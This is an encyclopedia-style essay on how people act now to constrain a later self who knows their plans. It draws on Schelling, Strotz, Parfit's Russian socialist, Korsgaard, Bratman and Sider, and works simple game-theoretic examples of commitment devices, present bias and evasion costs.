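# Opposing a future self that knows all of one's plans

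## What it means to oppose a later self

People sometimes act now to stop themselves from doing something they expect to want later. For example, a drinker decides tonight not to drink tomorrow. She does not trust the decision to last, so she pours her whisky down the sink and leaves her bank card with her sister. When she wants a drink tomorrow evening, she will remember both precautions and exactly why she took them.

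Can a plan like that work against someone who knows all of it? In a harder version of the question, the later person is far more intelligent than the planner. A related question is how a person who can choose her own future values might avoid creating the conflict. Economists have studied the everyday case since the 1950s as a problem of self-control. Philosophers approach the problem through personal identity and time travel, and decision theorists through agents that can rewrite their own values.

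The planner is the *earlier self*, and the person who wants the drink is the *later self*. These terms refer to one agent at two times and leave open whether the two are the same person, a question on which theories of personal identity disagree. To *oppose* a later self is to act now to stop it from doing or getting what it will want. In the lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Schelling (1982) claimed only that people act *as if* two selves took turns in command, though he admitted that the longer he thought about it, the less reason he saw to rule out the literal version. A looser definition that once circulated on LessWrong, a rationality forum, was that future selves are agents that one can strongly influence and strongly cares about. A reader quoted in *Technical implication* replied that one's worst enemy would then count as oneself. The definition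 therefore also needs the ordinary link through time.

### Who acts first and who knows more

The earlier self moves first. She can take away options (no whisky in the house) and resources (no card), and she can alter the later self's body and mind. Schelling mentions drugs that make alcohol nauseating and tranquillisers that hold fears in check. The later self cannot do the same in return. By the time she objects, the whisky has been poured away, and remembering that doesn't undo it. But she knows what the earlier self planned, and she also knows how the evening has turned out, which the earlier self could only guess at. She may find that the bar now takes payment by phone, or that a friend has turned up with wine.

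So the earlier self has to predict both what she will want and what she will be able to get, and she can be wrong about either. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) thought this uncertainty explained why people do not commit themselves in advance more often, since they will also give something up to keep their options open. He compared a person over time to a family of brothers who share an estate. The oldest always decides how to divide the year's proceeds, and everyone knows that each year the oldest will die and the next will take over. The brother in charge can set up a trust that his successors cannot revoke, or he can lavish money on his favourites while he is still in control. His successors may resent how he spent the money, but they cannot change it.

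There is something odd about predicting one's own actions. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a friend with a windfall who, when asked what he will do with it, says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but says he is only forecasting, and that anyone who knows him would forecast the same. He is treating his own conduct as a matter for speculation when it is his to decide. The same complaint could be made against the drinker: if she does not want to drink tomorrow, why not just decide not to? But tonight's decision does not settle what she does tomorrow, because she will decide again then. The complaint has much less force against someone who makes the forecast and gets rid of the whisky than against someone who makes it and does nothing about it.

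Schelling reports the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion that the contest is usually lopsided in another way, because one self plans ahead and sets constraints while the other, once in command, thinks only about the current episode. Such a later self would be much easier to oppose than one who remembers the whole plan and can think about it. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, had already noticed that the "flesh" is often as ingenious as the "spirit" at getting round the spirit's stratagems.

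### Knowledge, ability and wants

A later self's knowledge, abilities and goals can each change without the other two changing. They are easy to confuse, especially when the later self is supposed to be very powerful, so it helps to look at cases where only one of them changes.

Someone with hives ties mittens on before going to bed. This is one of Schelling's examples, and he points out that it works in much the same way as tying mittens on a child. The sleeper has an urge to scratch, no idea that there is a plan, and no useful fingernails. Compare Captain Ahab in the old film of *Moby Dick*, with which Schelling opens his 1982 lectures. A whale has taken Ahab's leg, the ship's blacksmith is coming with a hot iron to cauterise the stump, and Ahab begs the crew to stop him. Schelling insists that until the iron touched him Ahab understood the stakes as well as anyone. Three sailors held him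 down, and his understanding got him nowhere. (Here the crew do the opposing, but an earlier Ahab could have asked them to.)

Schelling gives a less gruesome example from his own life. As a boy he wanted to toughen himself for Antarctica, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. He was warm when he made that decision. The cold boy who woke in the night cursed the warm boy for removing the blanket, was too cold to fetch it, and resolved to put it back the next day. But at the next bedtime the warm boy was in charge again and left the blanket off. The cold boy knew the whole plan and had a strong motive to stop it, but he had no control over what happened at bedtime.

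The two boys would have had no conflict if they had wanted the same thing. Knowledge and ability affect who wins, but a conflict requires a difference in wants or beliefs. Schelling's test involves a traveller who knows that he will want to watch the late film tonight. Normally he makes sure that his hotel room has a television. When there is a conflict, he asks for a room without one *because* he knows that he will want to watch, and he might even pay extra for it. Wants that merely vary over time do not produce this. With such wants, Schelling writes, "There can be competition but there is no conflict." For example, a ski trip next winter may compete with a week at the seaside now for the same money, but the person planning both is happy to let his winter tastes govern the winter.

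Differences in belief are harder to justify as grounds for opposing a later self. Suppose a smoker arranges to pay a forfeit whenever anyone catches her smoking, and later learns that she is terminally ill, or that she is one of the people whom tobacco does not harm. Schelling gives both discoveries as examples of good reasons for changing one's mind. Her values are the same, but she knows more, and her earlier self would have dropped the forfeit had she known it too. An earlier self who expects the later one to remember all the evidence, gather more and reason soundly from it has no reason to oppose whatever the later one comes to believe. If she can already predict which way new evidence will change her beliefs, she should change them now. Opposition on grounds of belief makes sense when she expects the later self to reason badly. Someone who will not get up when the alarm goes off may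 be too drowsy to picture what being late for work will be like, and that is a fair reason for putting the clock across the room.

### What the later self remembers

A later self with perfect knowledge of the plan is an idealisation, because real people forget. In a popular article, Clearer Thinking (2015) warns that a year from now one may have forgotten the lessons that make a plan seem sensible today. The drinker, for example, may remember her plan in detail but little of the hangover that prompted it. Schelling calls memories of pain and discomfort notoriously unfaithful, and he wonders whether the man who resolves to run three miles every morning is looking decades ahead to a healthy old age or has just forgotten how unpleasant it is to gasp for breath.

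It is still useful to assume that the later self remembers the whole plan, because this gives the earlier self the hardest version of her task. A plan that works against someone who remembers all of it will usually work against someone who remembers half. The exceptions are plans that depend on the later self's memory. For example, a penalty for drinking won't deter someone who has forgotten about it.

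Even a perfect memory contains only what the earlier self knew. Schelling's example is a person who throws a key into the darkness, where nobody can find it until morning. The later self remembers the throw and the reason for it, but she doesn't know where the key landed because the earlier self didn't know either. If the earlier self had put the key in a drawer, the later one would open the drawer, since, as Schelling remarks, it is hard to hide something and forget where. Perfect knowledge of a plan therefore includes every step the earlier self took and why she took it, but not how each step turned out.

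### Where the conflict comes from

Two ordinary things set people against their later selves: time-inconsistency and lasting changes in values.

*Time-inconsistency* means preferring one plan now and, with no new information, a different one when the time to act comes. Shefrin (2025) gives two typical forms. People put a task off until tomorrow and then put it off again, or they settle which risks they would accept tomorrow and change their minds as events unfold. Strotz showed how this can happen to somebody whose every expectation comes true. In his model a person at date $\tau$ scores a whole path of consumption $C(t)$ by adding up the satisfaction it gives at each date, with a weight on each:

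$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction at date $t$, and the weight $\lambda$ depends on how far off that date is, so the weight can change as time passes. Strotz might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, a reason that stays the same all year. But if he also cares more about things that are close, he gives the date more weight as it approaches.

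Strotz proved that the later self will confirm the earlier self's plan only if $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$, so that each further unit of delay shrinks the weight by the same proportion. He called this the "harmony case". The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. With any other discount function, the person will in general abandon the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

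Suppose a drink tomorrow evening would bring 10 units of pleasure and cause 15 units of misery the morning after. The drinker counts everything that is not immediate at half its value, a factor that economists call present bias and write as beta. Tonight both the pleasure and the misery are in the future, so the drink scores $0.5\times10-0.5\times15=-2.5$, and she resolves to abstain. Tomorrow evening only the pleasure is immediate, so the drink scores $10-0.5\times15=+2.5$, and she drinks. If she instead had a constant discount factor of 0.9 per period, the drink would score $10-0.9\times15=-3.5$ at the moment of choice and 0.9 times that one period earlier. Both scores are negative, and they would have the same sign whatever the payoffs, because the earlier score is always 0.9 times the later one.

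The earlier self can prepare for this kind of reversal because it is predictable. It also tends to be temporary. By the next morning, the woman will probably agree again with her earlier decision to pour the whisky away.

The drinker can expect tomorrow's hangover to change her mind, but a lasting change in values may never reverse. LessWrong's *Value Drift* defines value drift as a change over time in a person's values or goals, often in ways nobody intended, and lists life experience, personal growth and outside influence as causes. Another post on the forum, *Calibrating Against Undetectable Utilons and Goal Changing Events (part1)*, adds chance events and shifting hormones. The change is often slow, and the person's own plan can contribute to it. Alignment Forum's *Past and Future Selves* describes a person deciding whether to give to charity now or later, in a case where giving later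 would be better. But after fifty years of giving nothing away, she may no longer be the sort of person who gives, in which case she may not regret keeping the money.

The two sources also differ in whether anyone can say that the later self has gone wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* concentrates on agents who keep some large, continuing concerns but make choices that serve them badly. It sets aside people so fragmented by transformation that no such concerns remain, for whom inconsistency over time may be inevitable. The drinker plainly belongs to the first group. A convert or a disillusioned activist may not, and then there is no shared standard by which the earlier self's values should prevail. A philosopher on the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers considered someone to whom an angel reveals what he will want at sixty. He answered that people need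 some stability to make plans or promises, and so to have a self at all, but that rationality does not require any particular amount. People differ in how much they care whether their future selves share their values, just as some parents care a great deal that their children share theirs and others are content if the children are happy.

A commenter replying to *Calibrating Against Undetectable Utilons and Goal Changing Events (part1)* considered what a fully rational agent would do if she knew that her goals might change. She could accept the change as appropriate and look for a deeper set of goals behind both the old ones and the new, or she could "go to war with her future self". In that case she would make hard commitments in advance and avoid events that might change her. She would stay out of relationships if she was single and keep her hormone levels constant, artificially if necessary.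 The commenter saw that this might only make change less likely. A later self who changed anyway might well turn against the old goals and the fanaticism that had defended them. The agent would therefore have to anticipate that backlash and try to bargain with someone she could never talk to, with each side relying on its picture of the other.

The commenter doubted that such a negotiation would work in any standard way, since neither self can commit very well and the future self is hard to model. Both doubts seem right, though modelling is mostly a problem for the earlier self, because the later self remembers what her predecessor was like. Only the later self can check whether the other kept her side of the bargain.

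## Whether the later self is the same person

Suppose the drinker goes to her sister tomorrow evening and asks for her bank card back. If she is the same person who handed it over, she is asking for her own property and cancelling her own arrangement. If she is somebody else, the sister can refuse, but then the earlier self has been deciding how another woman may spend her evening. Neither answer brings back whisky that is already gone, but identity affects who has the right to cancel the plan, which matters in practice whenever the plan relies on a third person, as it does with the card.

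The phrase "opposing oneself" does not show that there are two people. Kant explained a duty to oneself as one part of the mind binding another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* replies that someone who pinches herself is not two selves, a pincher and a pinched. The drinker's case is harder because she wants different things on different days, so whether she is the same person depends on what connects a person from one day to another.

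### Identity as a matter of degree

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared the survival of a person to the survival of a nation. It may be unclear whether the English nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once historians know how far its people and political system continued, they have nothing left to find out. According to what Parfit calls the Complex View, a person's identity over time likewise consists in bodily and psychological continuity. According to the rival Simple View, identity is a further fact that always holds completely or not at all.

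Parfit splits the psychological part into two relations. *Connectedness* is the holding of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between different expressions of a lasting character trait. *Continuity* is a chain of such links. A woman of sixty may remember nothing of some day when she was twenty, so no connection of memory joins her to that day. There is still continuity of memory if on every day in between she remembered the day before. As he defines it, continuity either holds or it doesn't, but it is made of connections, and those can be many or few, strong or weak. (He sets bodies aside as morally trivial, though he admits that a full account could not.)

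Parfit supports the claim about degrees by imagining a range of operations. At one end, the surgeons replace nothing. Further along, they replace more and more of someone's cells with less and less accurate duplicates, until at the far end nothing of the original body or mind is left. The patient is clearly the same person after the first operation and clearly not after the last. He finds it unbelievable that identity disappears at a precise point in between. A believer in the Simple View can insist that it does and that nobody could ever find the point, but then whether somebody lives or dies depends on a few cells.

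Parfit therefore lets people use "I" for only the part of their lives to which they are now most strongly connected, and call the rest their earlier and later selves. But he says in his notes that people who talk this way are not reporting the discovery of a new type of thing, and that a convict and the man who committed the crime long ago are, timelessly, the same person. Asking when a self ended is like asking what marked the end of medieval England. The number of years between two selves is only a rough guide to how close they are, since an old man can be closer to himself as a child than to himself as a youth.

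On this view, the drinker tonight and the drinker tomorrow are about as closely connected as anyone is over time. They share nearly all their memories, projects and traits, and disagree only about one drink. Ordinary conflicts of self-control therefore take place within one self, and a second self would emerge, if at all, only after a lasting change in values.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit's example of such a change is a nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse her consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that he regards his ideals as essential to him. If he loses them, he wants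 her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Parfit thinks the Complex View makes it more plausible that a promise binds only the self who makes it. If the young man promised the peasants their land, the landowner he becomes might say that he himself had promised nothing. But a promise made *to* someone can cover that person's later selves, since "I shall help you, and all your later selves" is a perfectly good promise. An earlier self may therefore do better to get promises from others, as the young man does from his wife, than to rely on its own.

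The landowner knows every detail of the plan. Unlike a burglar, he can also argue that he is her husband, that she made the promise to him, and that he releases her from it. Most people believe that someone of sound mind can always waive a promise made to him, whatever its terms. Parfit contrasts the case with that of someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging without supposing that a different person is doing it, because addiction clouds judgement. Nothing clouds the landowner's judgement, so if his wife shares the common belief about promises, she can think herself still bound only if the man releasing her is, in some sense, not the man she promised. She owes her refusal to the young man, who can never withdraw his request, because by the time he wanted to he would be gone. Giving in to the landowner would betray the man she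 married, even if she feels that she has obligations to the landowner as well.

Parfit holds that the story involves only one person, with two successive selves. But weak connections between those selves are not enough to establish the wife's conclusion that her husband can no longer release her. Parfit distinguishes a descriptive use of "later self", which means only that the connections have weakened, from an evaluative use, which means that the weakening matters morally. He admits in a note that he moves from the first to the second in telling the story. The wife could know everything about how her husband has changed and still have to decide whether he has lost the power to release her. Parfit is right that she cannot choose her beliefs, but this belief is partly a moral judgment. He claims only that the Complex View makes it more plausible, and denies that the view entails it.

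The wife could refuse her husband even if he is the same person and has merely changed his mind. Two explanations of her refusal allow for this and need less metaphysics than Parfit's. She might reject the common belief that the person who receives a promise can waive it, and hold that her husband can't waive this one because he asked for it in those terms. Or she might think that the peasants now have a claim to the land, in which case it would hardly matter who her husband was.

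Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the story violates the principles meant to explain it. If one self cannot bind another, it is unclear what right the young man had to sign away an inheritance that would come to his later self. A partial answer is that the document disposes of property, and an earlier self can reduce what its successor receives without committing the successor to anything, as the eldest brother does in Strotz's family. But the objection still holds as a complaint about fairness. The more distinct the two selves are, the easier it is for the wife to refuse the landowner, but the more it seems that the young man gave away land that belonged to someone else.

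The wife will have changed as well. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, and he cites Parfit's claim in his later book, *Reasons and Persons*, that connections weaken considerably over such a period. If she too is a new self, she never made the promise. Beck then playfully takes the reasoning further. Marriage vows end when a spouse dies, so if the husband lost his socialism, his wife would become a widow and could no longer give the wife's consent that the document requires.

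Beck's most damaging point is that the landowner has lost his ideals but not all his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the young man as a whole, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". If she keeps some of her obligation, the landowner keeps some of his power to release her from it, and Beck thinks no one can say whether the two cancel out. The young man can call his ideals essential, but that doesn't remove his other connections to the landowner. So the wife has to weigh two selves against each other, whereas Parfit's version gave her a clear answer. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has treated this weighing problem in general form.

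### One agent, because there is one life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard grants for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her identical to whoever will occupy her body in the future. She argues that she must still, for practical reasons, regard that person as the same agent.

She begins with what makes someone a single agent at one moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the nerves that join the two halves of a patient's brain, and one such patient went to hug his wife with one arm while pushing her away with the other. If the two halves always disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs, neither would get anything done. Because they share one body, they must settle on something. She also considers how choosing looks to the person doing it. People don't wait to see which of their desires will win. They choose between them for reasons, and so they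 treat some principle or way of choosing as their own.

Korsgaard then extends this over time. Careers, friendships and marriages take years, and even a trivial action takes the agent a little way into the future. She therefore reverses the usual order of explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She cannot make clear sense of a purely present self that has its own reasons and no stake in what comes later. She also replaces Parfit's comparison of a person to a nation with a comparison to a state, which exists once a group of citizens has adopted a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions, and so can act as one.

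Korsgaard's comparison leaves room for opposition. States adopt constitutions that tie the hands of later governments, and nobody concludes that they are two states. The drinker wouldn't pour the whisky away if she thought a stranger was going to have the hangover. Korsgaard's argument does count against the way the drinker is running her life. She will make tomorrow's choice herself, for reasons, but tonight she is treating it as an obstacle, like bad weather.

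This argument applies less easily to the young Russian. Korsgaard writes that successive occupants of one body would need each other's cooperation to have any kind of life. But the Russian needs very little cooperation from the landowner, because the document and his wife will carry out his plan. Korsgaard also says that an agent gets its reasons from whatever it identifies with, which need not be anything present. The Russian identifies with socialism, so he has a large stake in what happens to the land in twenty years and hardly any in what its owner will think by then. He seems to be a perfectly good agent with a long-term project that includes defeating his later self.

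For Korsgaard, whether he is the same person also depends on how he lost his ideals. She thinks a person can become very different and remain the same person if she brings about the change herself or is responsible for the reactions that produce it. Change that comes wholly from outside does not preserve her identity. On this view, a landowner who had read and argued his way out of socialism would still be the man his wife married, but one altered by a mad surgeon would not. Most disillusionment falls between these cases, and Korsgaard leaves open what to say about drastic change after a tragedy or trauma. Still, her view gives the wife something to investigate besides how much he has changed.

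Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, defends a milder practical view. He treats his whole life as a project, which allows him to marry, take on a thirty-year mortgage or start scholarship that will take twenty years. His concern for his future does not shrink as his psychological connections to it weaken. He borrows an example from Susan Wolf: parents discipline a small child for the sake of an adult to whom that child is only weakly connected. The drinker does much the same when she thwarts her self of tomorrow evening for the good of her self the morning after. Adams concedes that a radical enough break might put a possible future outside the project, but only if it goes beyond what normally happens in human lives. Losing the politics of one's youth surely does not. Someone with Adams's attitude could still give the estates away, but he would have to count the landowner's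 loss as his own.

### Plans that need the later self

Bratman (2017) argues in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that plans do much to unify an agent over time. A plan settles a question in advance, raises further questions about means, and rules out options that don't fit. Today's plan also refers to yesterday's and tomorrow's. Plans thereby create continuity of intention, one of the psychological links that theories like Parfit's count towards identity.

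Bratman takes an example from Sartre, about a young man who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he governs himself each time, but Bratman holds that he governs himself less well over time than if he had stuck to the first decision. The damage to self-governance over time can be limited to a smaller plan within a larger one, as when a law student switches from criminal law to tort law but still plans to get a degree.

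Bratman explains what holds a planner together by comparing her with people who act jointly. Each intends that they do the thing partly *by way of* the others' intentions to do it. Their detailed plans mesh, and all of this is out in the open. Someone who decides in the morning how she will answer questions at an evening interview stands in a similar relation to herself, because she expects to answer them through an intention she will still have then. Bratman means "together" only as a metaphor when he applies it to one person, and he insists that there is one agent throughout.

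The comparison gives a fairly exact test for opposition. The drinker intends not to drink tomorrow *whatever* she then intends. Her later intention has no part in carrying out the plan, which is meant to defeat that intention. The later self may know the whole plan, but knowing it does not make it her own, and the two selves are still not acting together.

Bratman says that Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself successfully over time but does not govern himself, because the ropes block his self-governance when the sirens call. So opposing a later self can succeed, but it falls short of the best kind of agency. How far short depends on whether a larger plan survives the change. If the drinker still wants to be sober in general, even while reaching for a glass, her larger plan continues and the arrangement with her sister serves it. The Russian's larger plan does not survive.

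The philosopher C. I. Lewis would have faulted the Russian as soon as he accepted the plan. Lenman (2009), in *The Politics of the Self*, quotes Lewis's account of consistency as "the non-acceptance now of what we shall later be unwilling to adhere to". The young man accepts the plan even though he expects that he may later be unwilling to adhere to it, but he has arranged things so that the plan does not depend on his adherence.

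Ferrero (2022) argues in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* that a single agent can get into this position because people can act, and can form or drop an intention, only in the present. He calls the place where this happens at any given time a "temporal self". A temporal self can affect later conduct only through causes that it sets going now or through what later selves choose to do. Ferrero imagines agents who exist for just a moment and calls their plans "ballistic", because the agents cannot control them once they are launched. The drinker at the sink is making a ballistic plan even though she will be there tomorrow. Ferrero holds that merely continuing to exist does not overcome this estrangement from one's distant selves. The selves have to share a practical standpoint that takes in more than the present. If he is right, someone can be continuous with her later self, and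 in that sense the same person, yet be wholly at odds with her.

### Influence, care and hatred

Stuart Armstrong proposed that one's future selves are the agents one can strongly influence and strongly cares about. He had in mind a future in which people could be copied. If Mr Jones is about to become two people, he can regard both as himself, since he cares about them and can influence them. Once the copies exist, they have little control over each other, and if they also care little about each other, neither is the other's self. Armstrong accepted that the ordinary idea of the self also includes a name, possessions and a thread of conscious experience, but he thought influence and care were the most fundamental part.

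Whether one's worst enemy qualifies depends on what "care about" means. One LessWrong commenter asked whether it meant that somebody has *a* value in one's utility function, the scale on which an agent ranks outcomes, or a *positive* value. A person who hates her enemy cares a great deal about what happens to him. Requiring a positive value excludes the enemy but admits one's children, and another commenter pointed out that it would also admit a slave whom his owner happened to like. A defender of the definition replied that it was incomplete, and that any definition should include caring because people who leave it out then have to wonder whether they can deduce it.

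On the positive reading, the drinker's later self counts as her, because she is thwarting that self for its own good. The landowner may not count as the same person as the young Russian, if the young man really cares nothing for him. That agrees with what the young man told his wife, but it makes the conclusion too easy to reach, since an earlier self who wanted to treat its successor ruthlessly could make the successor a different person just by ceasing to care. The neutral reading has an odder result, which is that the more firmly the earlier self controls its opponent, the more clearly the two are the same person. A later self with abilities far beyond the human range might not count as the same person on either reading, just because it was so hard to influence.

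The definition is also asymmetric. As a commenter noticed, I can influence my future self but she can do little to influence me, so by this standard she counts as me but I don't count as her.

### A stranger who remembers everything

John Locke held that a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later one's consciousness "can be extended backwards" to the earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains that readers usually take this to mean that the later person remembers the earlier one's thoughts and experiences. If Locke was right, a later self who remembers making the whole plan is the person who made it. That same memory makes her difficult to oppose, so she cannot keep this advantage and also claim that someone else made the plan.

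Memory matters less in other theories. For Parfit, it is only one of the connections between earlier and later selves. He thinks that a criminal who merely forgets a crime still deserves punishment for it and that changes of character seem more relevant, so presumably a perfect memory doesn't guarantee closeness either. Korsgaard thinks people overrate memory by imagining it as direct access to an earlier stage of the self, when it is one way of knowing what happened. She thinks the beliefs and desires that a person has arrived at or endorsed tie them to their past more closely than those that have simply stayed with them.

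Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, describes a case in which identity holds looking backward but not forward. He adapts James Thurber's story of Walter Mitty, a bored suburbanite who daydreams of heroic lives. In Sider's version, Mitty gets out of bed every night and fights crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers the dull days and the earlier nights, but Daytime Mitty does not remember the nights or know that they happen. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty *was* Daytime Mitty, since he can regret what he did during the day, but that Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. If somebody told Daytime Mitty about the crime-fighting, he would think of the crime-fighter as another man, lucky enough to be living Mitty's dream in Mitty's body.

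Sider's explanation is that each link supports identity from one side only. Memory gives a later self reason to identify with an earlier one. But learning that the crime-fighter remembers his day at the office gives Daytime Mitty no reason to think of the crime-fighter as himself. An earlier self's reason depends instead on whether he can anticipate the later self's experiences, form intentions that the later self will carry out, and fit the later self's actions into the story of his own life. Sider looks for another way to describe the case because he does not want to deny that identity, in the logical sense, is symmetric. As he expects, those who think that sameness of body settles the matter will reject his second judgement.

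He finds a milder mismatch in ordinary lives. The story people tell about themselves in old age usually includes their childhood, but to an adolescent that story is only one of many that might become hers. The landowner can easily include his socialist youth in his story, perhaps with some fondness, while the young man refuses to tell a story that ends with the landowner.

A later self could know everything about the plan and still be a stranger if she didn't remember making it. A thief who read the drinker's diary might learn every precaution and the reason for each without being her. If the later self had lost her memories and had only the diary, she would know as much as the thief, and whatever made her the same person would have to come from her body, her character or her unfinished plans. A later self who does remember making the plan has to recognize the planner as herself, so she can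 be a stranger only from the planner's point of view.

The young Russian says something close to this when he tells his wife to regard the landowner as somebody else. But Daytime Mitty has much better grounds for it, since he wakes every morning remembering nothing of the night before and has no way to reach the man who lived through it. The young Russian signed the document because he can imagine well enough being a middle-aged landowner who would rather keep his estates.

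## What the later self gains by knowing the plan

One way to find out what the drinker's later self gains by remembering the plan is to treat the evening as a game with two moves. The earlier self goes first and chooses an action $a$, such as pouring the whisky away. The later self sees what she did and makes the reply that best serves what she wants by then. Call that reply $r(a)$. The earlier self judges the outcome by her own standards, $u$, so she should choose the action that maximises

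$$u(a,\,r(a))$$

To do this, she considers each possible precaution, works out how a well-informed opponent would respond, and picks the one that leaves her best off after that response.

In the earlier example, the drink was worth +2.5 to the later self at the moment of choice. If the whisky is in the kitchen, she drinks it. Suppose instead that the earlier self has poured it away, and the nearest shop is a long, wet walk that the later self would give up 3 units to avoid. Going out for a drink is then worth −0.5, so she stays in. If the shop is next door and she would give up only 1 unit to avoid the trip, going out is worth +1.5, so she goes. She knows the whole plan in both cases, but what she does depends on how burdensome it is to get around. A *commitment device* is an arrangement that removes a later option or makes it more burdensome, and its *evasion cost* is what the later self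 would have to give up to get around it.

Half-measures do badly in games like this, because a later self who sees them can adjust. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as a planner called Ego, who moves first and splits a budget between a "Hot" self and a "Cold" one. Hot and Cold then buy from the same two goods, one of which tempts Hot more than Cold. They share a body, so each benefits from whatever the other buys. In a worked example, Hot would like 70% of the whole budget to go on the temptation and Cold would like 40%. If Ego gives Cold a fifth of the budget and Cold spends it all on the sensible good, Hot buys less of that good itself, and 70% of the total still goes on the temptation. Cold's share makes no difference until it passes 30%, because only then does Hot have too little money to reach its target.

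Ego wants to please both selves, so it mediates more than it opposes, but a planner who sided entirely with Cold would face the same obstacle. Filling the fridge to leave less money for whisky achieves nothing if the drinker's later self was going to buy the food anyway.

### Planners who see it coming

To choose well, the earlier self has to predict $r(a)$ correctly. Economists call a planner *sophisticated* if she correctly predicts her later preferences and *naive* if she doesn't. In an MIT lecture, the economist Schilbach defines the two extremes by what people believe about their future beta, which measures present bias. A fully naive person believes her beta will always be one, meaning no bias, while a fully sophisticated person knows exactly what it will be.

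Suppose a task costs 6 units of effort at time 1 and brings a benefit of 10 at time 2, and that beta is 0.5. At time 0 the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the task is worth

$$0.5\times(-6)+0.5\times10=2$$

At time 1 the effort is immediate and the task is worth

$$-6+0.5\times10=-1$$

so she skips it. The naive planner puts the task in her diary at time 0, counts on her 2 units, and gets nothing.

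Strotz thought that someone who sees this coming can either *precommit* or turn to what he called consistent planning. To precommit, she makes it impossible for her future self to skip the task, or arranges a penalty for skipping it. In consistent planning, she gives up plans that she won't carry out and looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Suppose there is a smaller version of the task, with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5. At time 1 it is worth $-2+0.5\times5=0.5$, so she will do it. At time 0 she values it at 1.5, which is less than the full task but better than nothing. The later self has no reason to upset this plan even if she knows everything about it, because the earlier self chose it to suit her.

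Strotz worked out consistent planning for a person using up a fixed stock of goods. He concluded that she should behave as if she discounted at a constant rate, with weights $k^t$, where $\ln k=\lambda'(0)$, the slope of her true discount function at the present moment. He thought nothing else about the function mattered to someone who cannot bind herself. He derived this by letting each self commit itself for a vanishingly short interval. He warned that the theory looked more complicated if time came in separate periods and each self controlled only its own, a version he had not finished working out.

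In Strotz's view, parents and social pressure teach most people to plan consistently, and their splurges and binges are lapses in which they act on their true discount function. But he held that such a person will always prefer to precommit if she is certain about the future. In the example, precommitment would bring her 2 instead of 1.5. People will even pay to precommit. Strotz had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

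### Penalties and how to dodge them

At time 1, skipping the task is 1 unit better for her than doing it, so an immediate penalty of more than 1 for skipping should reverse her choice. With a penalty of 3, skipping is worth −3 and doing the task is worth −1. She does the task, the earlier self gets her 2 units, and the penalty never applies.

But she can also skip the task and dodge the penalty. Suppose that a friend is supposed to collect the money and that she could lie to him at a cost of 0.5 in embarrassment. Lying is then worth −0.5, which beats doing the task at −1, and it makes no difference whether the penalty is 3 or 3,000. If $p$ is the penalty and $e$ is the evasion cost, she does the task only when

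$$\min(p,e)>1$$

Raising the penalty above the evasion cost therefore achieves nothing. She counts anything that happens at time 2 at half its value, so a penalty that falls then has to be greater than 2 to stop her. She discounts evasion costs in the same way, so if she won't feel guilty about the lie until the next day, the guilt has to be twice as bad to stop her.

Strotz had seen the importance of evasion in the case of debt. Someone who borrows is binding her later self to repay, and he thought the later self would naturally try to get out of it. "Inability to default is the force of the precommitment", he wrote. He also expected her to regret the arrangement, at least for a while, since it would have served no purpose if she were going to be happy with it.

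A high evasion cost blocks good excuses along with bad ones. Suppose the drinker falls ill, which raises the cost of the task to 12. Even the earlier self would no longer want it done, because its value from time 0 is $0.5\times(10-12)=-1$. But if she faces a penalty of 20 and has no way around it, she will do the task anyway. Schelling asked whether anyone could design a procedure for backing out of a commitment that had been skilfully designed to make backing out impossible. The earlier self would need to allow an exemption for illness but not for reluctance, and a later self who knows the plan knows to claim illness when she is only reluctant.

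### The hidden key

A later self who remembers the plan can defeat a secret more easily than a penalty. Suppose the drinker locks her whisky in a cabinet instead of pouring it away. She can hide the key in one of two places, and her later self will have time to search only one. If the later self finds the key, the earlier self loses 10. She could instead throw the key in the river, but then she loses 6 whatever happens, because she will have to pay a locksmith next week to get at the other things in the cabinet.

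| Cost to the earlier self | Later self forgets | Later self remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the key | 5 | 10 |
| Destroy the key | 6 | 6 |

A later self who forgets the plan has to guess where the key is and finds it half the time. The earlier self then loses 5 on average by hiding the key, which is better than losing 6 by destroying it. A later self who remembers the plan always finds a hidden key, so hiding it loses the full 10. But she can't recover a key thrown into the river, so the earlier self, knowing that she will remember, destroys it that way and loses 6. The later self's perfect memory therefore increases the earlier self's loss by only 1.

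Knowing the plan has also left the later self worse off by her own standards. If she had been forgetful, she would have had an even chance of a drink, but now she has none, because the earlier self foresaw that hiding the key would fail and did something harsher.

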